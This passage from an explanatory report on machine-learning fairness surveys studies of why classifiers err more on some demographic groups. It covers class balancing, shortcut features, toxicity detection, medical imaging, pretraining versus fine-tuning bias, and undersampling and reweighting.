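- Upsampling draws examples from the smaller classes more often, so that training batches are balanced on average.
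- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class.

The experiments used ConvNeXt-V2, a pretrained image network, fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, fine-tuned on CivilComments. (The classes in MultiNLI are already balanced.) Each result is an average over three runs, and the models trained until they fit the data almost completely.

With either upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell sharply during training and ended no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues call this a "catastrophic collapse". These two datasets have the most unequal classes, with ratios of 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1. The collapse did not occur on Waterbirds, where the ratio is 3.3 to 1.

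The likely reason is overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class. CelebA has 1,387 training images of blond men. If each of the 20 epochs has as many draws as there are images, upsampling shows the model each image of a blond man about 67 times and each image of a person who is not blond about 12 times, compared with 20 times for every image without balancing. Balanced batches prevented an initial drop in accuracy on the rare class in experiments by Francazi and colleagues, but they can evidently do harm later in training. Well-timed early stopping seems to avoid the collapse.

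Subsetting avoids repeating examples but can discard important ones. Cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds removes about 70% of them. This leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the discarded images all show people who are not blond, a class with nearly equal numbers of men and women. All 1,387 blond men remain, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Subsetting gave the best result there, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%.

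LaBonte and colleagues also tried a mixture, which discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. It did best on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), with class ratios of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 after discarding. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting. Choosing a method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, gave the same winner on each of the three datasets.

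In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) kept each fine-tuned model's representation fixed and trained a new last layer on held-out data. Retraining with unbalanced classes did not improve worst-group accuracy, but retraining with balanced classes could raise a model that had done very badly under upweighting on CelebA to about the level of subsetting. The representation must therefore still have contained the information needed to recognise blond men, which the original last layer had used badly.

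### Larger pretrained models do not help by themselves

LaBonte and colleagues tested pretrained models with 3.4 million to 88 million parameters for images and 4.4 million to 109 million for text. Average accuracy rose with size whether or not they balanced the classes. Worst-group accuracy generally rose with size only when they used a suitable balancing method, by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, it stayed flat or fell, most severely on CivilComments. A developer who only switches to a larger model could therefore improve average accuracy without helping the worst-served group.

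These results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks did not harm the worst group, but they had not balanced the classes. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the experiment with balancing, increasing the size of ResNets improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds much more than it did without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy but did not change the effect of size. The regression theories of model size also reach different conclusions, depending on their assumptions about the groups.

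The quality of pretraining also matters, but more for some shortcuts than others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has a similar design but stronger pretraining. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on a test of sentence pairs that share most of their words, while BERT scored about 52%. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, lower than BERT's 59.0%. BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%. Better pretraining may teach a model that two sentences with the same words can mean different things, but it does not remove the association between identities and toxicity in the fine-tuning data.

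The two shortcuts also seem to be stored in different parts of the model. Retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 71.8%. On MultiNLI, the same retraining lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining the last layer cannot undo a reliance on sentence patterns that is spread across three labels.

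There is less evidence on larger models, and it does not concern demographic groups. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on factual recall and found that size did not reduce the harm from misleading correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 11 billion parameters, that process both images and text. When a larger share of the training examples broke a shortcut, the models did better on such examples and worse on ordinary ones, so they had probably been using shortcuts for the ordinary ones. The housing audit's 70-billion-parameter model is hundreds of times larger than any that LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned, so their findings may not carry over to it.

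### Minority examples are more spread out within a class

Even with the best class balancing, LaBonte and colleagues found a difference in how fine-tuned models represent the groups. For each group, they measured how much its examples vary along the direction in which they vary most. This is the largest eigenvalue, λ, of the group's covariance matrix. They then compared the two groups within each class:

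ρ = λ<sub>minority</sub> / λ<sub>majority</sub>

In all four datasets, minority examples were at least as spread out as majority examples with the same label, except in one CelebA run. A wider spread could make it harder for one boundary to keep all the minority examples on the correct side. The pattern does not hold across classes, since a majority group in one class can be more spread out than a minority group in another.

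In 9 of 12 runs, including all those on CelebA and CivilComments, the class with the largest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. Random matching would give 5 or 6 such runs. But repeated runs on the same data are not independent, and the match held in only one of three runs on MultiNLI.

Small samples may exaggerate the difference. Noise tends to inflate estimates of the largest eigenvalue, just as it inflates the largest of several measured gaps, and Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Small samples cannot explain the result for CivilComments, where the minority group among harmless comments has over 90,000 examples. The wider spread there may simply reflect how varied comments about race, religion, gender and sexuality are. LaBonte and colleagues describe the spread as a potential source of the gaps but did not test whether reducing it would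 narrow them.

### Shortcuts that are easier to recognise than the label

Whether a model relies on a shortcut also depends on how easy the shortcut is to detect. Hall and colleagues tested this with small photographs and pictures of clothing. They randomly assigned each original category to a positive or a negative class, then inverted the colours of some images and treated inverted and normal images as two groups. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. The groups were equal in size, but some combinations of group and class were four times as common as others.

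Networks can very easily detect whether an image is inverted. By Wang and Russakovsky's measure of amplification, the networks exaggerated the association between inversion and the label, especially early in training. They quickly became accurate on the common combinations of inversion and label but improved much more slowly on the rare ones. The exaggeration shrank as the networks learned to recognise the objects themselves.

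When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the label and the object the group, the networks at first understated the association. In another test, the researchers blended a picture showing the label with one showing the group. The networks understated the association when the group picture was faint and exaggerated it when that picture was clearly dominant. The correlation in the data was the same in each comparison, so the difference must have come from the relative difficulty of the two recognition tasks.

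Exaggeration was greatest in the smallest and largest networks. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because they cannot learn much else, while large ones can recognise both the object and the inversion and use the inversion to become more confident. Small models did best on the worst group in the 2020 experiments, which seems to conflict with this result, but those models were trained with a reweighted loss that penalised errors on the minority more heavily. Hall and colleagues used the ordinary average loss.

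*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that when the misleading feature was simple, such as a watermark on photographs of faces, models relied almost entirely on it, and accuracy on the minority groups dropped steeply.

All these groups are artificial. Gender is probably easy to recognise in a biography that contains pronouns, which would fit De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that removing the pronouns narrowed the gaps between men and women. But nobody has varied how recognisable a demographic group is with as much control as in the experiments on artificial groups.

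### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity detection offers the best evidence about shortcuts that involve people. Ravuru and Srivastava edited comments to test whether classifiers use identity terms that correlate with toxicity in the data. They used one language model to propose possible shortcut patterns and another to remove them without changing the comments' meaning. Of the ten patterns that passed statistical checks on CivilComments, six contained identity terms. Removing the patterns lowered the toxicity scores that both BERT and RoBERTa gave the comments. Because an edit often removed several patterns at once and may have changed other things, each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

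*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar problem in toxicity scores derived from a language model's internal representation. The scores that best predicted toxicity ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group. The effect was small when identity and toxicity were uncorrelated in the training data. The same problem could explain why false positives became more uneven in Atwood and colleagues' classifier, which also had a new output layer on a fixed representation. Of these toxicity studies, only theirs compares a trained classifier with its zero-shot version. The others found large gaps after training but cannot show that training widened them.

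Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments. Its overall error rate was 5.35%. The table shows how much higher the error rate was for comments that mentioned a group than for comments that mentioned no identity. It also gives two ranking scores, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

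| Group mentioned | Test comments | Extra errors | Toxic comments without an identity rank above harmless ones about the group | Toxic comments about the group rank above harmless ones about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 276 | 19.9 points | 0.780 | 0.763 |
| Black people | 146 | 16.7 points | 0.764 | 0.756 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 16.5 points | 0.801 | 0.848 |
| Muslims | 247 | 9.3 points | 0.823 | 0.868 |
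| Christians | 474 | 3.8 points | 0.912 | 0.933 |

Sampling error cannot account for the largest gap, since the standard error of the error rate for comments about white people is only about 3 points. Across all comments, the classifier had a ranking score of 0.940 for placing toxic comments above harmless ones, but it often gave harmless comments about these groups higher scores than toxic comments that mentioned no identity. This pattern fits a shortcut in which the classifier treats a mention of these groups as a sign of toxicity. The choice of threshold cannot explain it, because ranking scores do not depend on the threshold.

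On the second score, the classifier does fairly well at ranking comments about Christians against one another, but much less well for comments about white or black people. A shortcut that raised the score of every comment mentioning a group by the same amount would not change how those comments rank, so removing it would not fix these errors. Toxicity in discussions of race may be harder to recognise, the human labels may be less consistent, or the training data may contain too few examples.

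## When a group's share of the training data matters

A shared decision rule, scarce examples, the order of learning and shortcut features are all reasons to expect a classifier to do better on a group as the group's share of the training data grows. The most direct way to test this is to train the same model on datasets that differ only in that share. Such experiments have found effects ranging from none to more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

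A group's accuracy can improve with every added example and still be lower than another group's when each makes up half the training data, because its cases are harder to classify or its labels contain more mistakes. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from confusing whether a group's share affects its accuracy with whether equal shares would close the gap.

### Chest X-rays of men and women

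In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an image network to detect 14 chest diseases, after it had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which 56.5% show men, and made training sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women. Men and women contributed the same number of cases of each disease, so changing the share of women did not change how common each disease was. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

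The network did worse on each sex when it had trained only on the other. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training data, its average result across all diseases was significantly worse than with a balanced training set. Raising a sex's share above 50% made no significant difference, so a balanced set worked as well for each sex as a set of the same size that contained only that sex. The drop for the under-represented sex also appeared with two other network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert. The levelling off above 50% fits the group scaling law, in which each extra example from a group helps less than the one before.

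Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, analysed the same two datasets but used only one X-ray per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible. Patients had between one and 184 X-rays each, so a few people could otherwise have dominated the training. The researchers trained separate classifiers for each disease on data from 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten random splits, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

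Weng and colleagues found that the share of women in the training data affects the results, strongly for some diseases, but does not explain the whole gap between men and women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the classifiers did better on men in the NIH data even when they had trained only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women regardless of the share of women in the training data. Later papers cite this study as a case in which more images of women did not help women, which is a stronger claim than the study's own conclusion.

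One suspected cause was breast tissue, which can hide parts of the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), a review, notes that breast tissue causes difficulties for human radiologists too. But when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, accuracy fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They then tested each pneumothorax classifier on the dataset it had not been trained on. A large gap appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, wherever the training images came from. That gap must therefore come largely from the test images or their labels. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs of more labelling errors in the NIH data.

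*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points to chest drains, the tubes doctors often use to treat a pneumothorax, as another possible cause. In both datasets, classifiers were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a drain. A classifier that relies on drains will do better on whichever sex more often has one when the X-ray is taken, and which sex that is could vary between hospitals.

The two studies also differ in ways that could change how much the share of women matters. Larrazabal and colleagues kept the number of disease cases equal between the sexes, while Weng and colleagues let it differ as it does among real patients, so changing the share of women also changed how common the disease was in their training data. Weng and colleagues also used a step size one-thousandth of the other study's initial step size, which may have kept their networks closer to the pretrained state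 and reduced the training data's influence.

### When training on men works better for women

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex for Abdominal Organ Segmentation*, found cases in which a group did better without any of its own examples in the training data. Their models outlined organs in abdominal CT scans, so this was not a classification task. They trained models on men only or women only, with equal numbers of scans, and measured how well each outline overlapped with a human one. The table shows how the overlap score for kidneys changed when the training scans came from the opposite sex:

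| Dataset and organ | Women's scans | Men's scans |
|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator, right kidney | +3.6% | −5.9% |
| TotalSegmentator, left kidney | +2.5% | −6.2% |
| AMOS, right kidney | +0.3% | −0.1% |
| AMOS, left kidney | +1.3% | −0.4% |

Training on women clearly worsened segmentation for men in TotalSegmentator, but training on men did not worsen segmentation for women in either TotalSegmentator or AMOS. In AMOS, it led to a statistically significant improvement for women's left kidneys.

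Čevora and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training scans matters more than the patients' sex. In TotalSegmentator, kidney volumes had a standard deviation of 80 mL among men and 69 mL among women, so training on men exposed models to a wider range of sizes. Rolf and colleagues' skin images showed a similar asymmetry between older and younger patients. The explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation across a few training sets.

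### Eleven training sets for each attribute

Alloula, Jones and colleagues ran a much broader test in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They used four tasks:

- telling odd digits from even ones in coloured images
- detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays
- telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones
- detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, with BERT

For each task, they trained a base model on a random sample of the data. They then fine-tuned it on eleven training sets per attribute. These sets were all the same size, but one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The attributes included sex, age, race, technical features such as the angle of an X-ray, and a random split as a check. Each result is the average of nine fine-tuning runs.

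They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share changed, then averaged the slopes for the two groups. A slope of 0.05 means that accuracy rises by 5 points between a share of 0% and a share of 100%. Accuracy here weights the two labels equally. These are some of the slopes, in percentage points:

| Task | Groups | Last layer trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
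| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Men or women | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Toxic comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Toxic comments | Race mentioned or not | 0.4 | 3.7 |
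| Toxic comments | Religion mentioned or not | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Toxic comments | Gender mentioned or not | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Toxic comments | Random split | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The paper's main text reports slopes from 0 to 0.14 on real data. The upper end describes full-model training much better than last-layer training, where no attribute's average slope exceeded 0.02. So how much of the model a developer trains seems to matter as much as which group is scarce.

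The share of women in the training data barely affected the detection of fluid around the lungs but clearly affected performance on the skin task. In the toxicity data, only 3% of comments mention sexual orientation. If accuracy on these comments followed the average trend, raising their share to 50% would add about 4 points.

The loss changed about twice as fast near the two ends of the range (0–10% and 90–100%) as it did overall, which a straight line does not show. A developer may therefore gain more by adding the first examples of a missing group than by perfecting the balance later. Smaller fine-tuning sets made the X-ray model slightly more sensitive to a group's share of the data.

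### Three explanations that fit only some datasets

Alloula and colleagues checked three common ideas about which groups benefit most from a larger share: groups that were rare in the base model's training data, groups on which the base model did badly, and groups in which one label is much more common than the other. None of these traits correlated consistently with the slopes. For example, X-rays that show a medical device, such as a tube, were a small minority of the base model's data, but giving them a larger share in fine-tuning hardly reduced the model's loss on them.

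Some of the data do support these ideas. In the toxicity data, the base model's accuracy and the imbalance between labels correlated very strongly with sensitivity to share (0.93 and 0.95, ignoring sign). The base model's accuracy also correlated moderately with sensitivity to share in the chest X-rays (0.52).

The toxicity result is hard to interpret because the groups differ in how often comments that mention them are toxic. About 26% of comments that mention sexual orientation or race are toxic, compared with 10% or 11% for the other groups. Raising the share of either of these two groups, which had the largest slopes, therefore also gives the model more toxic examples. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of toxic comments, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with diseases, would separate the effect of a group's share from the effect of more toxic examples.

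### Separation within a label

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the pretrained model represents the group's examples differently from other examples with the same label. For example, if the model's last layer represents toxic comments about religion and other toxic comments similarly, the model can learn to recognise both kinds from examples of either, but if the representations differ, it needs examples of each.

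The digit task is the clearest example. A digit's colour has nothing to do with whether it is odd, and the base model represented red and green digits similarly. Fine-tuning on red digits alone worked about as well for green ones. Low and high digits were about twice as far apart in the representation as red and green ones, and accuracy on either kind fell sharply when that kind was missing from the fine-tuning data. All these groups were equally frequent, had the same mix of labels and started with the same accuracy, so the three common explanations don't account for the difference.

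To measure separation, the researchers use the total variation distance. If *p* and *q* are the distributions of two groups' representations, divided into bins, then

TV = ½ · Σ<sub>b</sub> |*p*(*b*) − *q*(*b*)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Comparing only examples with the same label prevents a difference in label mix from counting as separation.

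They also prove a limit on how much the group shares can matter. Take two classifiers with the same fixed representation but last layers trained on different group shares. If the separation between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group *a*

|Acc′<sub>a</sub> − Acc″<sub>a</sub>| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|

A group's accuracy can change by at most 2ε plus the size of the change in overall accuracy. A last layer divides the possible representations into a region for each label. Since the groups' distributions differ by at most ε, the fraction of a group's toxic comments that fall in the "toxic" region is within ε of the fraction for all toxic comments. The same holds for harmless comments, so the group's accuracy is within ε of overall accuracy. This is true for both classifiers, so the change in the group's accuracy is within 2ε of the change in overall accuracy. With a separation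 ε of 0.03 and a change of 0.2 points in overall accuracy, the group's accuracy can change by at most 6.2 points.

The result applies to any classifier built on a fixed representation, but not to full fine-tuning or LoRA, which change the representation. A small separation rules out a large effect, but the effect can still be small when the separation is large. Most of the limits that Alloula and colleagues calculated were between 0 and 25 points, far above the changes they measured. For skin lesions, the limits were always above 50 points.

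The method for estimating separation weakens the guarantee further because it compares the groups on one number in the representation at a time and averages the results. Two groups can overlap on every number and still be easy to tell apart using a combination of numbers, so the true ε may be much larger than the estimate. Small samples can instead make the estimate too high, because random fluctuations look like separation.

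### How well separation predicts sensitivity

The evidence supports the hypothesis as a rule of thumb better than it supports the bound. When only the last layer was trained, separation correlated with sensitivity to a group's share in all three real datasets. When Alloula and colleagues trained the whole model, either from pretrained weights or from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Separation stayed roughly constant as the shares changed, which may be why a prediction made before fine-tuning still worked.

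These correlations are based on few attributes. The skin data have only five, so a correlation there would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant on its own. A correlation of 0.33 would not be significant in any of the datasets. The pattern is convincing mainly because it recurs across different tasks and models.

To test cause and effect, Alloula and colleagues trained the base X-ray model with an added penalty that pushed the groups' representations together. Separation between the groups fell by about 13%, and the average accuracy slope across five attributes fell from 0.01 to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have removed information that the model needed for diagnosis, and a model that has learned less has less to gain from any particular group. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

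They also tried the method on two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each pretrained on over a million images. Both models separated X-rays by technical attributes, such as the view, more than by age, race or sex. The researchers therefore correctly predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data by view or type of scanner would help more than balancing by race or sex. Balancing by the technical attributes raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by race or sex hardly changed it. The correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 across these tests, and was 0.78 when they fine-tuned CheXagent with LoRA.

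A developer could use the same check before paying for more data. For the housing model, the developer would compare the representations of men and women who reached the same placement. If the representations were very similar, the shortage of women would be a less likely cause of the gap. But the dataset has fewer than 95 women across four placement levels, and Alloula and colleagues already consider their estimates less reliable when the smallest group has 60 images.

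### A smaller group can have better results

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, compared models that write radiology reports from chest X-rays. In one of their datasets, White patients were the largest racial group but did not have the best scores with any of the existing models they tested. Black patients almost always had the best scores, though they had less than half as many images as White patients. In a second dataset, patients over 65 were the largest age group and never had the best scores.

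The scores measure how closely a generated report matches a radiologist's, so they also depend on how varied and complicated the radiologist's reports are. Older patients, for instance, may have more findings to describe. The pattern also appeared in general-purpose models such as Qwen2.5, which suggests it does not come from one model's fine-tuning data.

Group share may still matter. Black patients' scores might be even higher with more examples, just as a larger share can improve results for women in a task where they still trail men. Bhosale and colleagues resampled the training data to balance race, age and sex, but they did not vary one group's share while holding everything else fixed. On a measure of clinically significant errors, the gap between racial groups was 15.3 points with resampling and 8.0 for a similar model without it. Chance could account for much of that difference,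 because each gap is between the best and worst groups, and a breakdown of the test reports includes only 51 from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients.

### Do gaps come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning data?

If separation in the pretrained model determines whether a group's share of the training data matters, then the error gap after fine-tuning depends on pretraining as well as on the fine-tuning data. Several studies have compared the influence of the two.

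Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. The first was to predict occupations from biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, with pronouns removed. The second was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where they measured false positives for comments containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before fine-tuning, they altered the pretrained model by adding random noise, removing a direction associated with bias from its word embeddings, or replacing all its weights with random ones.

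These changes had little effect on the gaps between men and women in the occupation task. Without pretraining, the gaps followed almost the same pattern across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), although accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. After the researchers removed the bias direction, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

The fine-tuning data predicted the gaps much better than the pretrained model's biases did. When the share of women in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's was 6.5% higher. A large change in the pretrained model's association between pronouns and occupations went with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. In the toxicity task, when comments with an identity term were toxic 10% more often, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher. A typical difference in how negatively the pretrained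 model described a group went with a 3.7% rise in the false positive rate.

It would be natural to conclude that balancing the fine-tuning data should fix the problem, but it did not. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until men and women were equally common in each occupation, and the pattern of gaps hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). Removing every comment that contained an identity term also left the pattern mostly intact in the pretrained model. The table shows how closely the pattern of false positives across identity terms matched that of the ordinary fine-tuned model:

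| | Comments with identity terms kept | All such comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the reference) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the model could learn it from neither the pretraining text nor the fine-tuning data. Both come from the internet and contain many of the same associations, so either can produce much of the same bias. When either source could produce the gap, we can't meaningfully say what percentage comes from each. Removing one source can have little effect, even if that source alone would have been enough to cause the gap.

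These correlations show which terms or occupations have the largest gaps, but they don't measure the size of those gaps. The size of the bias did seem to depend on the data, since a 10% reduction in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% lower false positive rate for the pretrained model. In the toxicity task, the model without pretraining is also an imperfect comparison because it was only 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained model.

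Changing the model before the final fine-tuning can work better if the change goes deeper than the word embeddings. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a language model on one task with a bias-reduction method, then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned it normally on another task. They report that some of the reduction in bias carried over. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, since the reduction itself came from a round of fine-tuning.

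### How quickly new data overwrite inherited bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, deliberately built the bias into the pretrained model. They trained one image network to tell men from women and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of 11 other features, and measured the difference between women's and men's false positive rates.

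On four of the eleven features, including earrings and bags under the eyes, the network pretrained on gender was more biased than any of the other three networks. On the other seven, at least one of those networks was as biased or more so. Inherited bias was more likely when the feature was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and harder to recognise than gender.

With enough fine-tuning data, the networks had the same gap however they had been pretrained. This took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The remaining gap was not necessarily zero, because gender and the feature could still be correlated in the fine-tuning data.

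In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a network pretrained without labels had a gap of 46 points in false positive rates. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without making the network worse at ranking the images. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points, with a small loss in performance.

Wang and Russakovsky also tested pretraining that leaves out part of a category. For example, a classifier that must recognise light hair might have been pretrained on blond hair but not brown. When they fine-tuned such networks on 128 images, the omitted kind made up 10% of the positive examples. Raising this share to 30% fully compensated for the missing pretraining in 6 of 12 such pairs. With 1,024 images, it did so in 8 of 12.

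The same approach worked on household objects from around the world. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection, had an accuracy of 8.4% on that collection. A network pretrained on more diverse photographs reached 13.1%. Raising the diverse share of the fine-tuning data to 20%, or about 13 more images, helped more than better pretraining did, and brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%. All three figures are low, even though an answer counted as correct if the right object was among the network's top five guesses.

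These results seem more hopeful than those of Steed and colleagues, who found that rebalancing barely helped. In the image studies, researchers directly controlled the correlation they changed. In biographies, balancing the number of men and women does not remove differences in how people describe men and women in the same job, and the model has already learned to recognise many of those differences during pretraining.

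Wang and Russakovsky also trained every layer. They note that earlier work found more persistent bias when researchers froze part of the network. Freezing layers limits how much the new data can change the network. This matters for methods like LoRA, which keep the original weights, and even more for training only an output layer.

Salmani and Lewis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, report a large difference in such a setting. They classified brain scans from 200 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. For one network, they used features pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the last three layers on the scans. They trained another network of the same design entirely on the scans.

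| Network | Accuracy | Gap between sexes | Largest gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, last layers trained | 92.3% | 0.95 points | 5.25 points |
| Trained from scratch | 91.7% | 0.34 points | 0.99 points |

The comparison changes two things at once, since the pretrained network also had far fewer layers to adjust. The gap of 0.99 points is also surprisingly small for so few people. Each person contributed 32 images, and if a network tended to get all of one person's images right or all of them wrong, six age groups of about 33 people would typically differ by more than 10 points by chance. One possible explanation is that the same people appeared in both the training and test data, in which case the network trained from scratch may have been better at memorising them.

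## What changing the data, the loss or the threshold does

Error gaps between groups have different causes, so a remedy that works in one case can fail in another. More minority data helps a classifier that has too few examples to learn from, but it cannot make one decision rule fit two groups that need different ones. Most remedies also require data on who belongs to which group, which developers often lack and the law sometimes restricts.

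### Collecting more minority data

The most direct way to address scarcity is to collect more examples. Chatterji and colleagues tested this on a set of small photographs, where one label was common and the other rare, using test sets with equal numbers of each. Adding images with the rare label raised accuracy sharply, while adding images with the common label barely helped.

In the score example, where the minority's scores run one point higher than the majority's, collecting minority examples until the groups are equal in size moves the best shared threshold from 0.08 to 0.5 and lowers the minority's error from 24.8% to 18.8%. Enlarging the balanced dataset doesn't lower that error further, but a separate threshold for the minority would reduce it to 15.9%. In some tasks, a group's share of the data has no effect.

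### Discarding majority data

Undersampling balances the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones. Chatterji and colleagues proved that in some settings, despite this loss of data, no other method can improve on undersampling by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They first showed that, in the worst case, any method's avoidable error shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the number of minority examples. They then showed that a simple classifier trained on undersampled data achieves this rate. It divides the inputs into bins and predicts the most frequent label in each.

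Like the bound, this result applies to rare labels and to groups whose inputs hardly overlap. When a label is rare, the classifier has to estimate whether it or the common label is more likely for a given input. It can't do this reliably with poor information about the rare label, even if its information about the common one is perfect.

Chatterji and colleagues also compiled published results, which show how undersampling compares with the best of several other methods in practice. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

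| Dataset | Undersampling | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| CelebA | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Undersampling discards 97% of the training images on CelebA and a similar share of the examples on MultiNLI. It still comes within about a point of the best method on CelebA but falls nine points short on MultiNLI, possibly because working out how two sentences relate takes more examples than recognising blond hair.

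Scarcity alone cannot explain why discarding data would ever work better than keeping it. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain this geometrically for linear classifiers that fit every training example. Training tends to place the boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two labels, and a larger sample contains more extreme examples.

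Suppose the scores for each label follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are far enough apart to separate the training examples. The most extreme of 900 examples with the common label typically lies about 3.2 from that label's average, while the most extreme of 100 examples with the rare label lies about 2.5 from its average. This puts the boundary about 0.35 too close to the rare label. Discarding 800 of the common examples moves it back to the middle, on average. If the scores are instead spread evenly over a fixed range, both samples reach almost to the edge, and discarding data makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups within a label, where the imbalance tilts the boundary.

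### Weighting examples by group

A developer can keep all the data and give each example a weight that depends on its group. With *k* groups and *n* examples, of which *n*<sub>g</sub> come from group *g*, the usual choice is

weight<sub>g</sub> = *n* / (*k* · *n*<sub>g</sub>)

With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the weights are 0.56 and 5, so each group contributes half of the total loss. Oversampling, which draws minority examples more often, has the same objective on average. In the score example, weighting has these effects:

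| | No weights | Minority counts 3 times | Minority counts 9 times | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0 and 1 |
| Majority error | 15.9% | 16.4% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Minority error | 24.8% | 22.6% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Overall error | 16.8% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Gap in false positive rate | 33 points | 30 points | 24 points | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 15 points | 18 points | 24 points | 0 |

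Full weighting makes the two error rates equal, but among 1,000 people the classifier makes about 25 more mistakes on the majority and only six fewer on the minority. The gap in true positive rates also grows. A weight of 3 adds only about five mistakes on the majority and removes two on the minority. Weighting can only trade mistakes on one group for mistakes on the other, because the classifier still has a single threshold.

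Oversampling and weighting have had mixed results. Repeating women's records did not consistently help the housing model, and balancing classes in this way made worst-group accuracy collapse in some image and text classifiers.

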